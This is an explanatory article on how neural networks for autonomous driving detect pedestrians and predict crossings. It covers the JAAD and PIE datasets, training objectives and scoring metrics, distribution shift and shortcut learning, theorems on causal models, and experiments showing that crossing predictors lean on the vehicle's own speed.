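# Learned pedestrian perception in autonomous driving: why it fails in new environments and how engineers test it

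## How driving systems learn to detect pedestrians and predict what they will do

An autonomous vehicle has to detect the people around it and predict where they will be a few seconds later. Neural networks trained on recorded driving now do most of this work. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) cites World Health Organization figures of about 1.19 million road deaths a year, more than half of them among vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians.

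These networks can score well on recordings that resemble their training data, but it is much harder to tell what they have learned. A network trained on thousands of crossings may respond to the things that make people cross, or to things that merely accompanied crossing in those recordings, such as a zebra crossing in view or a human driver already braking. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A correlation-based model is trained only to reproduce statistical associations in its data, with nothing to separate causes from cues that happen to occur alongside them, so it can rely on shortcuts and still pass every test in which the same shortcuts work.

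### One pedestrian, stage by stage

A car approaches a woman standing at a kerb, half turned towards the road. If the car uses the classical modular design, separate components process this situation one after another. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes these components in order.

Cameras record the scene, often together with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). To detect a pedestrian, the perception module draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the person in the image and labels it "pedestrian". Tracking then links the boxes from successive frames, so the system represents one person with a position and a velocity instead of thirty unrelated boxes a second.

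Crossing prediction is the task of deciding from a short observation whether a pedestrian is about to cross in front of the vehicle. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, by Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, established the usual form of the task. A model receives 16 frames, about half a second of video, ending one to two seconds before the event, and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross. The event is the moment she starts to cross or, if she does not cross, the last frame in which she is visible. The inputs can include her box coordinates, her body pose, the image around her and the speed of the ego vehicle, which is the one carrying the sensors. The gap before the event excludes people who are already crossing. Many earlier studies included them, which raised overall scores because those cases are easier to predict.

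Trajectory prediction forecasts a pedestrian's future positions. In *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues first estimate whether a person intends to cross, then use that estimate to forecast the person's path. Using the intention estimate alone reduced trajectory error by up to 4%, and adding a prediction of the vehicle's own speed brought the reduction to more than 11%. To show why intention matters, they give the example of a person at a bus stop who steps onto the road to look for the bus. A method that only extrapolates movement may treat that step as the start of a crossing.

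Finally the planner chooses a path and speed for the car, and the control layer turns the plan into steering and braking.

Engineers like this arrangement because they can debug and replace each part separately. Its weak points are the connections between the parts. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module may optimise a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and that the planner may work from a summary that omits useful detail. For example, the planner might receive a box with zero velocity for the woman at the kerb, but no information that she has turned towards the road.

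### What changes in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model is one network trained to turn sensor data directly into a driving plan, but it can still have distinct internal parts. UniAD, an influential research design that Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point, keeps detection, tracking, mapping and prediction inside the network and optimises them for the final plan. Such a network may still produce a box and a forecast path for each pedestrian. Simpler designs produce neither, and a pedestrian affects the output only when their pixels change the steering or speed, so testers have no separate crossing prediction to check.

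Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. In the first, imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce how human drivers used the wheel and pedals in fleet recordings. In the second, reinforcement learning, the developers reward outcomes such as wider safety margins and fewer interventions. They do this partly in simulation, where they can stage rare events.

According to the same account, Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single camera-based network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024, and began a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025. Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras, lidar and radar and operate within a mapped area that the company expands in stages. Rivian and Volkswagen have formed a venture based on end-to-end technology, as have Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA. Carmakers planned to launch human-supervised end-to-end systems from 2026.

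Nebot and Berrio Perez expect large driving models to handle unfamiliar situations better because fleets expose them to so many situations. Guan and colleagues are more reserved, because a policy that drifts away from expert behaviour can enter states that are rare in its training data, where its errors compound.

### JAAD and PIE, the two public datasets

Companies keep most of their fleet data private, so public research on crossing prediction relies largely on two datasets from York University in Toronto. *TrajFusionNet+* (September 2026), which presents a new crossing predictor, describes them as the most popular in the literature.

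*Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) describes a dataset of 346 clips, each 5 to 15 seconds long, cut from about 240 hours of driving. Its table of locations lists 287 clips from Kremenchuk, Ukraine, but the table's rows add up to 357 clips. *Pedestrian Motion State Estimation From 2D Pose* (2021) lists 60 clips from North America and 286 from Europe, which add up to 346. With either total, Kremenchuk accounts for roughly four fifths of the clips.

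The Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) dataset has a labelled box around each pedestrian and, for those who interact with the driver, timed labels for behaviours such as walking, standing, looking and crossing. Each clip is also tagged with the weather, the time of day and whether there is a designated crossing. The driver's behaviour is recorded only in categories ("moving slow", "slow down"), not as numerical speeds. York University's JAAD dataset page lists 2,786 pedestrians, of whom 686 have behaviour labels; 495 of those cross and 191 do not. Researchers use either the subset with behaviour labels or the complete set, which adds about 2,100 people who are mostly well away from the road.

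PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) is larger and more uniform. It contains over six hours of continuous footage from downtown Toronto, all filmed in daytime in clear or overcast weather. The dataset has frame-by-frame behaviour labels for 1,842 pedestrians, along with the car's exact speed, heading and GPS position from an onboard sensor.

PIE also has a label for intention, and it is easy to misread. Nobody asked the pedestrians. Rasouli and colleagues showed clips to viewers, five in a laboratory and over 700 online, and asked whether the person wanted to cross. Each pedestrian received 15 answers on a five-point scale, and the average became the label. The viewers agreed closely, but the label remains an opinion about appearances, and all the online viewers lived in Canada or the United States. By this measure 898 people intended to cross and did not, 512 intended to and did, and 430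 had no such intention. (York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page gives slightly different counts, with 519 crossing.)

### What training minimises

In supervised training, each recorded example comes with the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights in small steps to reduce its average error. Landry and Akhloufi (2025), in *TrajFusionNet*, write out both of the usual objectives. For trajectories, they average the squared difference between predicted and recorded values over every example, every future frame and every box coordinate, with ego speed as one more value. For crossing, they minimise a weighted cross-entropy:

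L = −(1/N) Σ [ α · y · log(ŷ) + (1 − α) · (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ) ]

Here N is the number of examples, y is 1 if the person crossed and 0 if not, ŷ is the network's predicted probability of crossing, and α sets the weight of people who crossed relative to those who did not. The loss for each example ranges from almost zero when the network is confident and right to a large value when it is confident and wrong.

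Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 pedestrians crossed when the ego vehicle was slowing, and 20 of 100 crossed when it was not. A network that always outputs a crossing probability of 0.5, whatever the car does, has an average cross-entropy of 0.69, with both classes weighted equally. One that outputs 0.8 when the car slows and 0.2 otherwise gets 0.50. Training will therefore favour the second network, whether the slowing encouraged people to cross or the driver slowed because they had already begun to cross.

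Real recordings show pedestrians reacting to cars and drivers reacting to pedestrians. "Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)" (2016) describes a woman who hesitates while the car is still moving and speeds up once it yields, and a driver who slows after noticing someone ahead. The paper concludes that deep learning lacks the ability to establish causal relationships, which is a stronger claim than the training objective supports. A network can learn a real cause because causes help it predict, but the objective doesn't reward a cause more than an equally predictive correlation. The same is true of imitation learning, where the target is the human driver's actions. Reinforcement learning changes the objective, because the reward depends on what happens after the model acts, but simulated pedestrians react only as their programmers made them react.

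A model's average score can also improve while its predictions for pedestrians who cross get worse. In their benchmark, Kotseruba and colleagues compared models trained on JAAD's behaviour subset with models trained on the complete set, which adds more pedestrians on the pavement. The extra pedestrians raised every score by 10 to 20%, but most of the improvement came from people who were not going to step into the road. Among pedestrians who did cross, the share that all three leading models missed rose from 3% to 10%, and the share that all three got right fell from 69% to 40%.

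### How researchers keep score

A common measure of crossing prediction is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen pedestrian who crossed a higher score than a randomly chosen pedestrian who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Accuracy alone can make a poor model look good, so AUC is a useful check. On the complete JAAD dataset, a program that always answered "will not cross" would be right about 82% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. The model Kotseruba and colleagues proposed with their benchmark reached an AUC of 0.86 on PIE. On JAAD's behaviour subset, its accuracy was 0.58 and its AUC was 0.50, so it was no better than chance at ranking pedestrians who would cross above those who would not.

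Trajectory models usually output several possible paths, and minADE (minimum average displacement error) measures the error of the most accurate one. The distance between predicted and true position is averaged over all time steps for each path, and minADE is the smallest of these averages. Only the best path counts because nobody can know which way a person will go. But *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) cites a warning that best-of-several scores can hide unrealistic paths among the rest. A model that always predicts one path into the road and one along the pavement will do well on minADE, but its output won't indicate which path the planner should prepare for.

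End-to-end plans have a similar problem. Guan and colleagues note that a plan's distance from the human driver's recorded path is easy to compute but often fails to measure collision avoidance or recovery from the model's own mistakes.

### When the street differs from the data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians classify distribution shifts by what changes, writing x for the inputs and y for the answer.

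- **Covariate shift**: the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between a given input and the answer holds. A model trained on PIE's daytime footage meets pedestrians at night. They may behave as before, but they look different.
- **Label shift**: the frequency of the answers changes, while crossers and non-crossers each look the same as before. In JAAD's behaviour subset 72% of pedestrians cross; in PIE about 28% do. If nothing else differed, a model trained on the first would overestimate crossing in the second, which is a failure of calibration (agreement between stated confidence and how often it is right).
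- **Concept shift**: the same input now goes with a different answer. A person who stands at the kerb and looks at the car is about to walk in a town where drivers yield, and about to wait in one where they do not.

Moving to a new place in the real world combines these changes. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) presents a dataset from Indian roads, where most encounters happen away from signals and crosswalks and the recording car's median speed is 30 km/h. In the PIE dataset, the recording car is stationary in many frames. Shortcuts are especially vulnerable to such changes because a cue that used to accompany a behaviour can stop doing so even when the causes of the behaviour stay the same.

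Developers limit the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. Waymo's bounded service area is part of one. An ODD reduces the range of shift but does not eliminate it, since clothing, roadworks and crowds vary inside any boundary. It also helps engineers identify gaps in the evidence. PIE has no night footage, and the standard benchmark excludes JAAD's clips of night and bad weather, so a high score on either does not measure how well a system works on a wet evening.

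### When a model has captured a behaviour

What would it take to say that a model has learned how pedestrians behave, beyond how they looked in the recordings? A workable test is this: a model has captured a behaviour to the extent that its output changes when a cause of the behaviour changes and stays put when an irrelevant feature changes. Bring the approaching car closer to the woman at the kerb, and the predicted chance that she steps out should fall. Change the colour of her coat and it should stay where it was. (What actually makes pedestrians cross is an empirical matter, with its own body of measurement.)

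The phrase "to the extent that" is needed because a model can be partly right. It may respond to the gap in daylight but ignore it at dusk, respond in the right direction but far too weakly, or respond correctly to the gap but also slightly to the coat.

Some features only partly explain whether a pedestrian will cross. A zebra crossing encourages people to cross, largely because they expect drivers to stop there, so a model should take account of it. But if the predicted chance of crossing jumps whenever stripes appear, even when a car is approaching at full speed, the model hasn't learned that the decision to cross also depends on whether drivers seem likely to stop.

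*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) separates estimating a pedestrian's intention from predicting their action and from assessing the risk of an event. In the PIE paper, Rasouli and colleagues took the view that traffic signals and the car's behaviour affect whether someone acts, but not their initial wish to cross. On this view, if the car brakes, the predicted probability of crossing should generally rise, while the estimate of intention should stay the same.

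Engineers cannot settle any of this directly from scores on recorded clips, because no two clips show the same woman at the same kerb with only the distance to the car changed.

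## The theory of why a model that fits its training data can fail elsewhere

A crossing predictor can fail in a new town even if its developers had unlimited recordings and trained it perfectly. An invented example with two cues shows why.

### Two cues in two towns

Suppose a model predicts whether a pedestrian will cross the road from two cues: whether the person is stepping towards the road, and whether a zebra crossing is in view. Half of all pedestrians cross. The step is a behavioural cue and is right 80% of the time everywhere, so 80% of people who cross are stepping towards the road, as are 20% of those who don't. The zebra crossing is a context cue and is right 95% of the time in the training town, where one is in view for 95% of people who cross and 5% of those who don't. The cues are independent given the outcome. Among people who cross, those with a zebra crossing in view are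 no more likely to be stepping than the rest, and the same is true among people who don't cross.

Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction from these two facts. It is easiest to use with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of crossing divided by the probability of not crossing. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. Because half of the pedestrians cross, the starting value is zero. Each cue then adds its weight if it points to crossing and subtracts it if it doesn't:

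log-odds of crossing = ± ln(0.80 / 0.20) ± ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ± 1.39 ± 2.94

The zebra's weight is more than twice the step's, so the total always has the zebra's sign. The best classifier for the training town therefore predicts "cross" whenever a zebra is in view and "not cross" otherwise, whatever the person is doing. Adding a second behavioural cue, as good as the step and independent of it, would not change this. At 1.39 each, the two behavioural cues would total about 2.77, which is still less than the zebra's weight.

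In the training town this classifier is right 95% of the time, and no other rule that uses the two cues does better. Minimising cross-entropy gives the same weights, with an average loss of 0.16, compared with 0.50 for a model that uses only the step. More recordings from the same town would make the weight estimates more precise, but the zebra would still outweigh the step.

In the new town, a zebra crossing is in view for half of the pedestrians who cross and half of those who don't, so it doesn't help predict who will cross. Its correct weight is now ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0, but the model still uses 2.94, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. A model that used only the step would have stayed at 80%.

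| What the model receives | Predicted chance of crossing | Share who cross, training town | Share who cross, new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step, zebra | 98.7% | 98.7% | 80% |
| No step, zebra | 82.6% | 82.6% | 20% |
| Step, no zebra | 17.4% | 17.4% | 80% |
| No step, no zebra | 1.3% | 1.3% | 20% |

Predictions match outcomes in every row for the training town, so a calibration check there would find nothing wrong. In the new town, the model is badly overconfident. When the cues agree, its confidence is 98.7% and its accuracy is 80%. When they disagree, its confidence is 82.6% and its accuracy is 20%. Each case makes up half of the encounters, so average confidence is about 91% and overall accuracy is 50%. The average loss rises to 1.16, which is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting a 50% chance.

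The third row is the dangerous case for a car, where someone steps towards the road away from any zebra crossing and the model gives a 17.4% chance of crossing when the true figure is 80%. Across the whole town, the model misses half of the people who cross. Zebra crossings could become a weaker cue in the same way on the Indian roads in the IDD-PeD dataset, where most encounters happen away from crosswalks.

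D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. The best predictor for the training data has to use the unreliable cue, so two networks with the same training should fail in the same way. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped on the training images but would be missing in use, when the network sees the lesion before any doctor has marked it.

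### Why networks favour cues that are easy to extract

The model in the example receives its two cues as inputs, but a real network has to extract its cues from pixels, and some are much easier to extract than others.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the two in these images: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. The network learned to use location, so it did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere.

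Which features are easy to learn depends on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, in which every pixel position has its own weights. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would have prevented the location shortcut, though it wouldn't prevent all shortcuts. They also describe a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Adding more data doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts, because large datasets also contain systematic biases.

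The loss function contributes to the problem. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains that once a network fits most examples with a shortcut, those examples do little to make it learn anything else. With cross-entropy, each training example's pull on the predicted log-odds equals the gap between the predicted probability and the true answer, which is 0 or 1. An untrained network outputs 0.5, so every example has a pull of 0.5. In the two-cue example, a network that has learned the zebra alone outputs 0.95 for a person who crosses at a zebra, so the pull drops to 0.05. The pull is equally weak for 95% of the training set. The remaining 5%, such as people who crossed with no zebra in view, still have a strong pull, but a large network can memorise them one by one instead of learning about the step.

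If this account is right, a different training objective should reduce the problem. Li and colleagues tested generative classifiers, which learn what inputs look like for each possible answer and then use Bayes' rule to choose between the answers. Such a model can't rely on the background alone because it has to account for the entire image. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, a standard classifier was right on 88.8% of familiar test images but only 32.2% of the group it did worst on. The generative classifier scored 96.8% and 79.4%. On a set of online comments, the generative classifier raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 61.4% but lowered accuracy on familiar comments from 90.6% to 79.8%. In the image tests, the standard classifiers were residual networks and the generative ones were diffusion models, so the architecture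 changed along with the objective.

In the two-town example, the shortcut was the more reliable cue in training, so it was statistically reasonable to use it. Networks can also rely on a shortcut more than its reliability justifies. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with two hidden features, one that was right 90% of the time and another that was no more reliable but had a stronger signal in the input. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the stronger signal than an optimal classifier would. The comparison matters because some reliance on a correlated cue is statistically correct.

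When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. If the signal was strong enough, they relied more on that feature even when it was less reliable. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had almost none, which suggests that the nonlinear units that make deep networks powerful also cause the bias. Hermann and colleagues derived the same pattern mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. In this analysis, a linear network had no bias towards features with stronger signals. A network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) was more sensitive to whichever feature had the larger product of signal strength and a measure of predictivity, so it could be more sensitive to a less reliable feature if that feature's signal was strong enough. The derivation relies on several approximations, including a simplified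 formula for the ReLU network, but the experiments don't depend on them.

In images, size had a similar effect. A standard image network relied more on a larger coloured shape than a smaller one, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. On Waterbirds, the background influenced the networks more than its reliability justified. Removing parts of the background, or its colour, improved bird recognition in images where the background was misleading. Hermann and colleagues did not test street scenes, but a zebra crossing can fill a large, high-contrast part of a camera image, while a distant pedestrian's turned head may cover only a few pixels. A network could well rely more on the crossing than on the head, even in a town where the head was the better cue.

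### Why equally accurate models can fail differently

D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained networks often have different defects, whereas the structural account predicts that they will share the same ones. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on test data like their training data but behave differently elsewhere.

This can happen in the two-cue example if the step and the zebra always agree in the training town and are each right 80% of the time. The best total weight is then 1.39, but any division of it between the two cues fits the data equally well. A model that puts all the weight on the zebra makes the same prediction for every recorded pedestrian as a model that puts it all on the step. In the new town, the zebra model is right 50% of the time and the step model 80%. Which one the developers get may depend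 on an arbitrary detail, such as the random numbers with which training starts.

To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. On the normal test images, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The small differences in accuracy on the normal images did not predict which copies would be more accurate on the pixelated ones. A larger network, first trained on about 300 million images, was far more accurate on the pixelated images (55.5%), but its accuracy on images with altered contrast still varied by 1.9 points.

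A medical imaging experiment in the same study more closely resembles fitting a new camera to a car. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUC varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. When two of the networks were compared, their calibration was nearly identical on each familiar camera type but clearly different on the new one.

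Engineers need to tell structural failure and underspecification apart because the remedies affect accuracy differently. In the original two-town example, ignoring the zebra raises accuracy in the new town from 50% to 80% but lowers it in the training town from 95% to 80%. In the underspecified version, the model that uses the step loses no accuracy in the training town, and developers only need a way to find it. Underspecification also limits what a successful test can show, because if a company retrains its pedestrian network on the same data with a new seed, the old network's results on unusual streets may not apply to the new one.

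### The theorem that robust agents must learn causes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what a model must know to perform well after many kinds of shift. In their framework, an agent receives observations, makes a decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. For a crossing predictor, the decision is the prediction and the score is the negative of the loss. Regret is the difference between the best achievable average score and the agent's own.

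The shifts in the theorem are local interventions. Each one changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, moving it by a fixed amount or reversing it. A mixture applies different interventions with chosen probabilities. According to the first theorem, the optimal policies under all such mixtures are enough to reconstruct the causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) and the joint probability distribution of all the variables that influence the score. This holds for almost all tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score and at least some shifts change which decision is best. The exceptions are tasks with finely balanced parameters, where a variable can change without altering the expected score.

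The two-cue example helps explain why this works. Two versions of the training town could produce identical recordings. In the first, the council painted zebras where people already crossed, and the zebras have no effect on crossing. In the second, the zebras cause people to cross. Suppose the council then reverses the zebras in a share p of scenes, painting them where there were none and removing them where they existed. In the first version, people ignore the change, and the zebra's reliability falls to 0.95 − 0.9p. Once p exceeds one sixth, the zebra is less than 80% reliable, so a good predictor should follow the step whenever the cues disagree. In the second version, people respond to the repainted zebras, so the cue stays 95% reliable and the predictor should never switch to the step. A predictor that decides correctly at every value of p must therefore contain information about which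 version is true. That information cannot come from the original recordings, because they are the same in both versions.

No real system is optimal, so the second theorem allows for some regret. An observer can then reconstruct an approximate causal model, though it may miss weak causal links. While the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. The third theorem is the converse, that an accurate enough causal model can be used to find policies with low regret under these shifts. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that has to work out the shift for itself needs everything that an agent told the shift needs.

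The theorem does not imply that a network with a high test score has learned causes, or that training on enough video will eventually produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that a model can't learn causal structure that its training data do not identify. Here, an agent has "learned a causal model" if someone could reconstruct that model from the agent's decisions across all the shifts. The network's weights need not contain a recognisable causal graph.

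Two of the assumptions fit driving poorly. The theorem requires good performance under interventions on every relevant variable, including those no camera can see, whereas an operational design domain includes far fewer changes. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to require less causal knowledge, but still some. The theorem also assumes that the decision leaves the world unchanged. That is reasonable for a prediction alone, but once the car brakes because of the prediction, the pedestrian may react. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but these theorems do not cover them. The theorems also do not cover shifts that introduce new variables, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the recordings were made.

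*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) makes the broader claim that any learning algorithm guaranteed to perform well in new environments must encode causal structure. The proof treats a feature as causal if its relationship with the answer stays the same in every environment, and it assumes that such features determine the answer. Much of the conclusion therefore follows from how the terms are defined. The argument does support the weaker claim that a model needs cues whose relationship with the answer is stable.

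### When accuracy on familiar data carries over

Shortcuts are not always as harmful as in the two-town example. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that test scores are often very informative for choosing between models. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern image networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they stretched both scales near 0% and 100% with a standard statistical function (the probit), the points often fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the test set, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of familiar data usually moved it along the line rather than off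 it.

Accuracy still fell after the shift, usually by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why. Each class is a cloud of points, and the shift shrinks the distance between the clouds, changes their spread and moves them in a random direction. When that direction is independent of the models being tested and the inputs have many dimensions, the models' accuracies closely follow a line relating accuracy before and after the shift. In one simulation the line has a slope of 0.7, and the better model stays ahead, falling from 95% to about 87.5% while the other falls from 80% to about 72%.

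The two-town shift has the opposite effect because it removes the cue that gave the more accurate model its lead. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data was also a poor guide in a real task, finding tumours in tissue images. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on images from a new one, where the staining and imaging methods differed. Familiar scores are therefore a reasonable way to rank models when a shift makes the task harder in general, but they become unreliable when it disrupts a specific cue that some of the models depend on. Engineers may not know in advance which kind of shift a new city will bring.

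This finding is compatible with underspecification because Miller and colleagues compared models with a wide range of accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same accuracy. Improving a pedestrian model from 70% to 90% may well help it in other cities, even if engineers can't tell from accuracy alone which of two 90% models will do better there.

### Stable cues and the direction of causation

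A cue can be useful in a new place without causing the behaviour. In the two-town example, predicting from the zebra crossing is more accurate than predicting from the step as long as the crossing cue is correct more than 80% of the time. If it were correct 85% of the time in the new town, removing it would make the model less accurate. Geirhos and colleagues observe that many shortcuts come from natural relationships, such as cows standing on grass, which is true on most farms but not on a beach.

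The reliable cue in the example, stepping towards the road, is an early effect of the decision to cross, so it isn't a cause of crossing either. It is reliable because people everywhere have to approach the road before they can cross it. A cause, by contrast, can vary in strength between places. A slowing car may encourage people to step out much more in a town where drivers usually yield than in one where they don't. A driving system most needs cues that keep the same relationship with behaviour throughout its operational design domain. Invariant risk minimisation is a training method designed to find such cues by comparing several environments. Causal knowledge is still valuable because it gives a reason to expect the relationship to hold in places that nobody has tested.

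The term "causal feature" is hard to apply to detection, because the pedestrian causes the pixel pattern, not the other way round. Richens and Everitt draw the same direction, from label to features, in their diagram of supervised learning. The term can only sensibly mean here something that the person produces in the image, such as an outline or moving legs. A shortcut is something that another object produces, such as the pavement beneath or a crossing nearby, and it would stay in the image if the person left.

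The direction of causation also determines how a model should adapt. Suppose the share of pedestrians who cross falls from 50% to 20%. If the cue is the step, which is an effect of the decision to cross, this is a label shift. The chance that a stepping person will cross falls from 80% to 50%, and the model needs a correction. If the cue is instead a large gap in the traffic, it is a cause of the decision. Suppose 80% of people who have such a gap cross, and crossing has become rarer only because large gaps have. This is a covariate shift, so the 80% still holds and a correction would introduce an error. Crossing prediction uses both kinds of cue, and the car's own speed can be either, depending on whether the car slowed before or after the person decided to cross.

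## Experiments that remove inputs, and the driver's speed as a shortcut

Engineers can test how much a model depends on the car's own speed by removing that input, or by removing every other input, and measuring how much the score drops.

### How to take an input away

An experimenter can train a new model on just one of a crossing predictor's usual inputs. If that model scores well, the input is strongly linked to the answer in that dataset, although a model trained on all the inputs may not rely on it. An experimenter can also train a model without one input to measure how much that input adds to the others.

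Both methods produce a new model. To test an existing one, the experimenter keeps its weights fixed and corrupts one input, either by blanking it or by shuffling its values between clips. If the input is the driver's speed, shuffling gives the model a realistic speed from a different clip, which is unrelated to whether this pedestrian crossed.

In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the ego vehicle's speed alone and ran shuffling tests on five published crossing predictors.

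### Predicting a pedestrian from the speedometer

They used the PIE dataset, where most crossings happened while the recording car was stopped or moving slowly. The speed-only model had no image, no box and no pose, so it had no information about where the pedestrian was or what they were doing. It reached an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 score of 0.74. (F1 combines the share of predicted crossers who did cross with the share of actual crossers the model found, and 1 is perfect.)

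PCPA, the model Kotseruba and colleagues proposed with their benchmark, has a listed AUC of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.77 with images, boxes, pose and speed. Three other predictors with the same four inputs have listed AUCs between 0.75 and 0.80, below the result for speed alone. This comparison is rough because the timing differs. The benchmark stops the video one to two seconds before the crossing, while Azarmi and colleagues used the half second before the pedestrian and driver noticed each other and then predicted half a second ahead, by which time a driver may well be braking.

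Azarmi and colleagues tentatively conclude that such a model learns the driver's behaviour instead of the pedestrian's. That is a reasonable reading, but the score doesn't show why slow cars and crossings go together. The driver may be yielding to someone about to step out, a red light may have stopped the car and let pedestrians cross, or the pedestrian may have decided to cross because the car slowed down. The study did not measure how often each of these happened, and the difference matters for a driverless car. It will also stop at red lights, so that part of the correlation should hold, but the part that comes from a human driver noticing the pedestrian and braking will disappear.

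In the shuffling tests, speed was the second most important input. Averaged over the five models and the traffic situations, shuffling it lowered AUC by 5%, compared with 9.2% for box coordinates, 4.6% for the image around the pedestrian and 1.4% for body pose. These averages probably understate the role of speed, because Azarmi and colleagues shuffled values only between clips of the same type. Among clips with a stopped car, every speed is zero, so shuffling them changes nothing.

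They also swapped speeds between types. When clips of crossings with a slowing car received speeds from clips with a steady one, AUC fell by 12.8%. When clips of people who stayed put in front of a steady car received speeds from slowing cars, it fell by 7.8%. (AUC needs both crossers and non-crossers, so the test sets must have been broader than these descriptions, as the paper's set notation also suggests.)

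The most worrying clips are those in which someone crossed while the car was accelerating. This happened in only 17 of the 216 clips with an accelerating car, or 8%. When the car was not accelerating, 36% of pedestrians crossed, so acceleration is strong statistical evidence that a person will not cross. PCPA recognised 7 of the 17 crossers, two other models recognised 5 each, and a fourth recognised 2. The fifth model's reported accuracy and F1 contradict each other. Seventeen clips is a very small sample, and people who cross in front of an accelerating car may be hard to predict from any input. Still, a model that relied on the driver's speed would fail in this way, and a missed crossing is especially dangerous when the car is speeding up.

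As a replacement for speed, Azarmi and colleagues proposed the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes:

ΔP = (earlier distance − later distance) / time between them

PIE has no distance labels, so the researchers estimated distances from the video with a depth algorithm. They then retrained three of the predictors with ΔP in place of speed. With ΔP measured over 15 frames, PCPA's AUC was 0.81, compared with the listed 0.86, and the other two models' AUCs fell by less. The models also became less sensitive to swaps between slowing and steady cars. The 12.8% fall in AUC shrank to 6.9%, and the 7.8% fall shrank to 4.8%.

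The study suggests that the new feature encourages a richer use of the relations between inputs, but a simpler explanation also fits. The distance to a person standing still straight ahead shrinks at exactly the car's speed, and it shrinks at nearly the same rate if the person is walking sideways across the road. ΔP may therefore carry much of the same information about the driver's braking as the car's speed does, with added noise from the depth estimates.

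### When the prediction controls the brakes

The earlier invented example shows what could go wrong once a prediction controls the car. Its model predicts a crossing probability of 0.8 when the car slows and 0.2 when it does not. On recordings with 100 pedestrians in each situation, the model has an AUC of 0.80 and misses 20 of the 100 people who cross.

Suppose the driver slowed only because they noticed people starting to move, and the driver is now replaced by a planner that brakes only when the predicted probability of crossing exceeds 0.5. The car approaches every pedestrian at a steady speed, so the model outputs 0.2 for all 200. The planner therefore never brakes, and the model never receives the slowing speed that would raise its prediction. The model misses all 100 pedestrians who cross, and its AUC is 0.5.

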